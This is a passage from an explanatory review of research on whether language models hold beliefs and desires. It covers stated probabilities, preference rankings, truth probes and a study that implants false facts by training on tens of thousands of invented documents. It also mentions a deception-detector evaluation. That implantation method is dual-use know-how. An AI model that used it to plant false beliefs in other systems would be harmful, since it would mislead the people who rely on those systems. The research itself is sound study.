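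Suppose a system gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent probability of illness but diagnoses the illness in only one group. If a larger share of that group turns out to be ill, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind, usually small, in all 16 combinations of system and task. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Part of the discrepancy may come from relying on one stated number. When Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from all 16 answers instead, little of it remained in the most capable language models.

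Models should also be more likely to diagnose an illness when they state a higher probability for it. They clearly were in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever clearly broke the pattern. Yamin and colleagues also reworded the request for a probability to say that answers would be scored by a rule that rewards honest estimates. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more.

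The systems did worse at obeying the rules of probability. If 30 per cent of patients smoke, and the chance of heart disease is 20 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for everyone else, then the overall chance is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 13 per cent. The systems typically violated such rules by much more than a statistical program trained on the patients' data did. A system whose stated probabilities matched its decisions well did not necessarily follow these rules well. An observer can therefore use such a system's beliefs to predict single decisions, but should not assume that those beliefs are consistent with one another as a Bayesian would require.

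Larger gaps appear when a system has to act over many steps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models playing games often fail to choose the best move even when their estimate of the situation is accurate. This happened whether a probe read the estimate from the network's activity or the model stated it in words. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar failures in simple grid worlds described in text. Changes in a system's beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which action it favoured. When the researchers transplanted written reasoning from a different decision, the system's action followed the transplanted text. Editing the network's activity gave them only limited control over the action.

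These failures matter most for claims that an agent acted *because* it believed something. An observer who knows what the agent believes may predict a sensible move that the agent never makes. On the stronger construal, a probe may also have found information that the network contains but does not use to choose its moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* acknowledges that its probes might capture only part of what governs action. The gap in the stated estimates is harder to explain away this way.

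### Preferences that fit a ranking but do not motivate

The belief-desire model needs desires as well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

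P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the language model picks x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as language models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found broadly stable, measurable preferences, using tests that economists apply to people's choices.

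Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a language model's choices come from a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight language models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive half-lives. If a model uses a single ranking with the same random noise for every item, and picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven broke this rule more often than chance would explain. The assumption that each answer came from one of several rankings often fitted their choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ran from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

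Their test does not quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives every outcome its own spread. A system that is sure about A and B but very unsure about C could almost always pick A over B, pick A over C only slightly more than half the time, and still have one ranking. Cycles are harder to reconcile with a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But several rankings cannot be the whole explanation either, because the fitted number of rankings was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task.

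Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the measured preferences do what desires do. They fitted rankings for seven language models, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then set four writing tasks and said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One prompt offered an outcome that the system had ranked high, and another offered one that it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. The researchers also tried simpler ways of getting better work:

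| Comparison | Share of wins for the expected side | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 combinations |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The systems could evidently write better, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high did not lead them to. Outcomes did have some effect, since the systems wrote worse when success would serve a plainly harmful cause. Someone can therefore predict further choices well by treating these preferences as a summary of forced choices, but will predict badly by expecting the systems to work for what they prefer, as the belief-desire model suggests.

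Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that language models give inconsistent estimates of what a user wants. If a system says that a user would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also say that $10 would compensate her for taking the clock instead of the lamp. No single utility function faithfully reproduced the systems' answers. This result concerns the systems' beliefs about someone else's desires, so it does not show that their own preferences are incoherent.

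### Looking for belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an inner state that is supposed to play the part of belief. It can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on matters where the language model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
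- Uniformity: one way of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the language model relies on the state, as it should on a belief, when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because on any usable set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true, and that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. The probes had apparently learned to detect something other than truth, because their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even though they had trained the probes on some negations.

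Language models may also fail to represent truth in the same way across all statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activity separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative statements. Researchers can test whether a model uses such a pattern by shifting it from true to false and seeing whether the output changes, but as of 2024 nobody had a comprehensive test of this kind for belief.

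A probe's failure on negations is stronger evidence against the probe than against belief, just as a faulty thermometer does not show that a room has no temperature. But the same results also give little support to the view that there are inner representations, and they come from language models that are now old.

### Implanting false facts

Another way to find out what it takes for a language model to believe something is to give it a new belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used three methods:

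- Prompting. They had another language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective.
- Direct editing. A program called AlphaEdit changed the network's weights to replace one association with another, such as a baking temperature of 350 °F with 450 °F.
- Training on invented documents. They generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the fact was true, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and trained the network on both.

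To measure how deeply a system believed a fact, the researchers first checked whether it used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A system that believes cakes bake at 450 °F should put that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Next, they challenged the belief by telling the system that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and having another language model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the network represented the fact the way it represents things it really knows.

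Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted systems used the fact in new tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Training on documents worked best, and systems trained this way often argued back. In a separate test, making Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering hardly weakened its belief.

The results for training on documents depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Could a strict probe detect it? |
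|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS | Held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf | Held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile | Yes |

The strict probe looked for any single direction of activity in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Falsehoods about events after the training data ended are the easiest cases, because they were often plausible to the system even before they were implanted. The system may still have believed a falsehood that the probe could separate from true statements. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly detected quirks of the invented documents, which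 contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the prompted facts as true, although the prompted systems often abandoned those facts when challenged. Prompting may have led the systems to accept the facts for the purposes of the conversation, in Friedman and Duede's sense, without believing them. If so, activity resembling that for a true statement is not enough for belief, even on a strong construal, and researchers also need to test how the system responds to challenges. The trained systems, by contrast, did much more than repeat the most recent thing said in the conversation.

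### Comparable failures in people

Many of these misfits would not stop anyone from attributing beliefs and desires to a person. Smolin and Wilder remark that people contradict themselves in the same ways. They tested no people, but older experiments support them. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When it was described as letting 400 people die, only 22 per cent chose it. The framing effects in GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were slight by comparison, though it faced different questions.

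People's preferences can also be inconsistent. Tversky showed in 1969 that one person's choices between gambles can form cycles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two bets and then set a higher price on the riskier one, a result close to that of Ford and colleagues. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas and found 2.57 effective rankings. But these answers came from many people, so they do not show that any one person has several rankings.

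The gap between preference and effort in language models has only a partial parallel in people, who work somewhat harder to do good but not in proportion to how much good they do. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope reported in 2018 that online workers pressed keys faster when this earned money for charity than when it earned nothing, but hardly any faster when the donation was ten times as large. People also act against what they know, as language models do, and Carruthers's example of the nail scissors shows this.

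A bigger difference is how much beliefs depend on context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that context affects the beliefs of language models far more than those of people or animals. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a language model from another company, and then found it hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the first statement changed its belief. They did not test people in the same way, but few people would change their minds about who they are because of one line of instructions.

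### Beliefs indexed to a context

Slocum and colleagues trained a system to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The system used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. An observer who attributes a single belief about gravity to the system will be wrong in one of the two settings.

The results suggest a version of the belief-desire model in which a language model believes something to some degree *in a context*. The context includes the conversation so far, any reasoning the system has written, and the kind of task or role it has taken on. To attribute a belief, an observer starts with what the system says and does in many fresh conversations, then adjusts for what has happened in the current one. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this is a new version of the model, not a new construal of it.

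To measure how much a model's preceding reasoning affects the probabilities it gives, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then give five probabilities after each. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, those given after a single piece of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 (10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1). Probabilities given after the same reasoning also generally predicted the models' decisions better than probabilities given after different reasoning about the same case.

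The context-indexed version should also improve other predictions. An observer would expect the gravity system to calculate with the wrong law and still mark that law as an error, at least after seeing it do each once. To tell whether a system is lying, a researcher would measure its belief in the same conversation, or in a copy of it, because the system may believe something different in another. Desires may also need to be indexed to context. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings hold when a system has to choose between outcomes, but they give no reason to expect better essays.

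An index that is too fine would make the version useless, because an observer who counted every prompt as a new context could fit any behaviour and predict none of it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest this is avoidable. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, presumably because the same network produced them, and for the strongest language models, a rule fitted to two domains carried over to the third. An observer should therefore add a context only when it improves predictions of answers that the observer did not use to choose it.
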